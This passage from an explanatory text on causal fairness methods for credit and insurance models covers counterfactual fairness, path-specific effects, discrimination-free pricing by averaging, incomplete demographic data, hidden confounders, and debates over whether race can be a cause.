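| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Leftovers only | 0.918 |
| Hidden knowledge only | 0.929 |

Fairness in this sense reduced accuracy only slightly. The researchers also simulated the results students would have had if their race or sex were different, assuming the hidden-knowledge graph was correct. In the model that left out race and sex, changing race altered the predictions, but changing sex hardly did because sex had little effect on test scores or earlier grades. Because the simulation depends on that assumption about the graph, it cannot confirm that the residuals or the estimated knowledge are free of racial bias.

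This condition is very hard for a lender to meet. If group membership affects which phone people own, some members of A who own phone 1 would have owned phone 0 had they been members of B, and their score would have been 2.4% instead of 3.6%. The shop's model therefore fails the condition even in world 2. A perfect forecast of default would also fail it if group membership affects who defaults.

Counterfactual fairness may also differ little from demographic parity, another name for statistical parity. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that algorithms that satisfy parity need only trivial changes to be counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that parity does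 not concern individuals. For any predictor that satisfies parity, one can construct a causal model that fits the data and in which the predictor is counterfactually unfair. This refutes the claimed equivalence, but it also shows how much a finding of counterfactual fairness depends on a causal model that cannot be determined from the data.

### Effects along chosen paths

A lender that wants to allow the path through income and block others needs path-specific effects. The simplest is the direct effect. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define it as

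E[Y(a, M(a′))] − E[Y(a′)]

where M is a mediator, a variable through which the attribute acts, such as income. Y(a, M(a′)) is the outcome if a person belonged to group a but had the income they would have had in group a′. The difference is the part of the attribute's average effect that does not pass through income.

The same approach can separate several paths. Nabi and Shpitser imagine a construction firm that considers applicants' strength and number of children, both of which affect hiring differently for women and men. They would let sex affect hiring through a strength test but not directly or through the number of children. Their method fits the most likely model that keeps the effect along the forbidden paths within a chosen limit.

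One causal method limits the direct effect of race on a prediction but allows race to act through prior convictions. A test of this method used records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In an unconstrained model, the direct effect of changing a defendant's race from white to Black was to multiply the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. Holding this multiplier between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out of the model reduced it to 64.0%.

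A second test, on US census data, predicted who earned more than $50,000. The forbidden paths were sex's direct effect on income and its effect through marital status. Together they multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16 for men compared with women. Leaving sex out kept accuracy at 82% but did not remove the forbidden effect. The constrained model removed it, but accuracy fell to 72%, which is worse than the roughly 76% achieved by guessing "low income" for everyone in the dataset. Accuracy fell partly because the method scores new people only by sex, age and nationality and discards even their education and occupation.

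Other researchers divide the whole gap between groups into direct, indirect and "spurious" parts. The spurious part comes from causes that differ between groups but are not effects of group membership. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) estimates a spurious effect of −2.6 percentage points for white defendants in the COMPAS data, about 85% of it due to age. In the census data, *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) attributes about 16 points of a 19-point gap between women and men to a direct effect of sex.

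"Direct" in these results means only that an effect does not pass through the mediators in the graph. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) studies 83,808 mortgage applications in Wisconsin, where lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. For simplicity, its graph uses only race, loan amount, loan purpose, debt ratio, age and sex. If lenders also relied on credit history, any effect of race through credit history would look direct.

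The same ambiguity affects the legal interpretation of these effects. Plečko and Bareinboim link direct effects to disparate treatment. But if a model never receives race, race can affect its score only through the model's inputs. When the graph includes all those inputs, the direct effect of race on the score is zero, even if the model reconstructs race from purchases. To detect the reconstruction, an analyst must classify the path through purchases as forbidden.

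### Averaging over the groups

A lender can also block the inference of group membership without judging each path, by using Pope and Sydnor's correction for proxy effects. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, call it essentially the same as their own method, for which they provide a general mathematical justification. The company first fits a model that includes the protected attribute. It then predicts each customer's outcome as a member of every group in turn, and averages the results using the same group shares for everyone:

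h(x) = Σ_z E[Y|x,z] · P(z)

This formula is the same as the one for a model without the attribute, except that P(z), the group's share of all customers, replaces P(z|x), its share of customers with traces x. The traces can therefore no longer affect the prediction by indicating which group a customer belongs to.

In world 1, the prediction is 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 2% = 3% for owners of either phone. In world 2, both groups have the same risk for a given phone, so the predictions stay at 3.6% and 2.4%. The table also includes a mixed world, where phone 1 raises the risk by 0.6 percentage points and being in group A raises it by 1 percentage point.

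| | World 1 | Mixed world | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the group: phone 1, phone 0 | 3.6%, 2.4% | 3.6%, 2.4% | 3.6%, 2.4% |
| After averaging: phone 1, phone 0 | 3%, 3% | 3.3%, 2.7% | 3.6%, 2.4% |
| Gap between A's and B's average score, after averaging | 0 | 0.36 points | 0.72 points |

Averaging therefore leaves any gap in the groups' average scores that results from traces that predict default within each group, including any part of the gap that stems from discrimination by employers. In effect, the method treats every permitted input as legitimate and removes only its value as a proxy for group membership.

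Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the method with invented health insurance data, in which women claim more often than men and make up 85% of smokers but only 45% of customers. Ignoring sex gives smokers an estimated claim rate of 0.229. Averaging lowers it to 0.200, because part of the higher rate came from the large share of women among smokers. Women account for 53.6% of the claims, but they would pay 47.8% of the total cost if the insurer ignored sex and 45.7% after averaging.

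The new prices cover only 110.77 claims, but the insurer expects 112. To make up the difference, it can raise all prices by the same amount or in the same proportion. It can instead count women as 48.3% of customers when calculating the average, which also closes the shortfall without using any customer's sex to set that customer's price.

The method works the same way whichever group is disadvantaged. In world 1, it lowers A's average prediction from 3.36% to 3% and raises B's from 2.64% to 3%. If B were a historically excluded group with lower risk, averaging would remove the partial reduction in predicted risk that its members get from a model without the attribute. Lindholm and colleagues state that their adjustment is not meant to correct historical or current injustices.

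### Working without complete data on the group

To fit the first model, the company needs customers whose group is on record, but many American lenders face legal obstacles to collecting that information. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), measures of counterfactual fairness cannot be applied directly to incomplete demographic data.

Guessing customers' groups is a poor substitute for knowing them. Suppose the shop in world 1 guesses each customer's group correctly 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to phone or default. If it treats the guesses as true, averaging gives 3.28% for phone 1 and 2.72% for phone 0, instead of 3% for both. Nearly half of the original difference remains because the phone still helps predict which guesses are wrong.

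The shop can correct for this if it knows how often the labels are wrong. If 74% of phone 1 owners are labelled A and 10% of all labels are wrong at random, the true share must be 80%. Zhang and colleagues apply discrimination-free pricing to protected attributes that insurers hold only in noisy or "privatised" form, such as answers scrambled at random, at a known rate, to protect customers. The error rate is usually unknown when labels are guessed from names and addresses, and those errors vary with where people live.

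*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* instead uses a neural network that can learn from data in which only some customers' attributes are recorded. Generali Lince and colleagues, who aim for statistical parity rather than the removal of proxies, show that a company can treat a guess at a customer's attribute as one more input instead of as the truth. All these methods still need some reliable information about how the attribute relates to the other data.

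Even complete records may lack comparable people. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a customer with a degree from a girls' college. The formula requires an estimate of what a man with that degree would cost to insure, but no such man exists. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses a German credit dataset in which no woman listed as single had borrowed to buy a car. A model can extrapolate from other customers, but nobody can check the result. Detailed behavioural data make this problem worse, because the more precisely a set of traces identifies a group, the fewer members of other groups share those traces.

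### Hidden causes and rival graphs

Under the graph that Lindholm and colleagues assume, the averaged prediction equals the average outcome that would result if the company set a customer's traces to x. This holds only if no unrecorded factor affects both the traces and the outcome. Suppose low income leads people in world 2 both to buy phone 1 and to default, but the shop does not record income. Giving a customer a different phone would then change nothing, so the 1.2-point difference is not an effect of the phone. The difference is still an accurate forecast within each group, which is what a lender needs, and the formula still prevents the phone from serving as a proxy for the group.

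Hidden causes are a bigger problem for estimates of direct and indirect effects. *Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) analyses 89,465 mortgage applications in New York, where the gap in denial rates between Black and white applicants was 7.9 percentage points. The paper attributes 77% of the gap to applicants' finances and calls the other 23% a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. Its causal graph includes hidden causes, such as inherited wealth, that affect both finances and denials. But its proof treats applicants' finances as if someone had assigned them, which is justified only if there are no such causes. If Black applicants have less inherited wealth than white applicants with the same debt ratio, and lenders respond to that wealth, part of the 23% comes from wealth.

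A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a result. Rajamanickam uses the E-value, which for a risk ratio RR is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If race were estimated to directly make denial 1.5 times as likely, the E-value would be about 2.4. To explain away that estimate, a hidden factor would have to be linked to both race and denial by risk ratios of at least 2.4, beyond what the recorded variables explain. Readers can judge whether such a factor is plausible, but they cannot determine from the formula whether it exists.

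Nabi and Shpitser suggest other responses when the effect along a forbidden path can't be calculated from the data. Researchers can measure the hidden cause, or a good substitute for it. They can limit a broader effect that includes the forbidden path and can be calculated, provided that the effects along all its paths have the same sign. They can also calculate bounds, the highest and lowest values compatible with the data. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows until the effect becomes calculable, which they call "redefining success".

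Bounds can also reflect uncertainty about the causal graph. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use software to list the graphs compatible with a dataset and discard those that contradict expert knowledge. They then estimate the effect many times under each remaining graph and report a range that covers the results. On COMPAS data, they found that being African American raised the risk score through spurious paths, and that being older lowered it directly. Ranges produced this way may be too wide to decide a case, or may include zero.

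More data will not always show which causal graph is correct. Kilbertus and colleagues reinterpret two graphs from earlier work by the computer scientists Hardt, Price and Srebro. The graphs can produce identical data on group, features, outcome and the best possible prediction, so recording the group cannot distinguish them. In one, the group affects a feature, which affects the outcome. In the other, the same feature is partly a copy of the group. If people regard that feature as legitimate, the prediction is acceptable under the first graph and discriminatory under the second. The example depends on effects that cancel exactly, which Kilbertus and colleagues argue can easily happen with predictors that people design.

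Counterfactual fairness needs the strongest assumptions. Kusner and colleagues accept that even experiments on every variable could not confirm the equations behind a counterfactual, and they describe their models as provisional. Where experts disagree, they recommend predictors that are approximately fair under several competing models. This protects against errors in one model, but not against a false assumption that all the models share.

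### Whether race can be a cause

Every method that relies on estimating what would happen if a person's race were different also faces philosophical objections. Many statisticians hold that there is "no causation without manipulation", and nobody can assign people a race at random. Some philosophers argue that race is a social category, made up partly of the neighbourhoods, schools and treatment that go with it. On that view, the idea of changing someone's race while holding everything else constant is incoherent.

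*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that users of counterfactual fairness must choose which imaginary worlds to consider and which of them count as close to the real one. Suppose a model scores customers partly by which phone they use. If a customer from group A had merely ticked the box for group B on a form, their phone and score would stay the same. If they had been born into group B, both might differ. The model could therefore be fair under the first counterfactual but unfair under the second.

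Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if all of them together are not. For example, researchers can measure the effect of perceived race by randomly assigning names to CVs and comparing employers' responses. American courts also use counterfactuals. In a 1996 ruling that Nabi and Shpitser quote, a federal appeals court said the central question in any employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way towards someone of a different race, with everything else the same.

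This defence works best for specific cues. An experimenter can change a name or a dialect and get a result that does not depend on a theory of what race is. For this reason, Kilbertus and colleagues define proxy discrimination in terms of interventions on proxies. The defence is weaker for a claim that race caused someone's income, because researchers have to specify which of many historical and social differences they mean by race. Averaging does not require them to specify this, because it uses the recorded group only to compare default rates.
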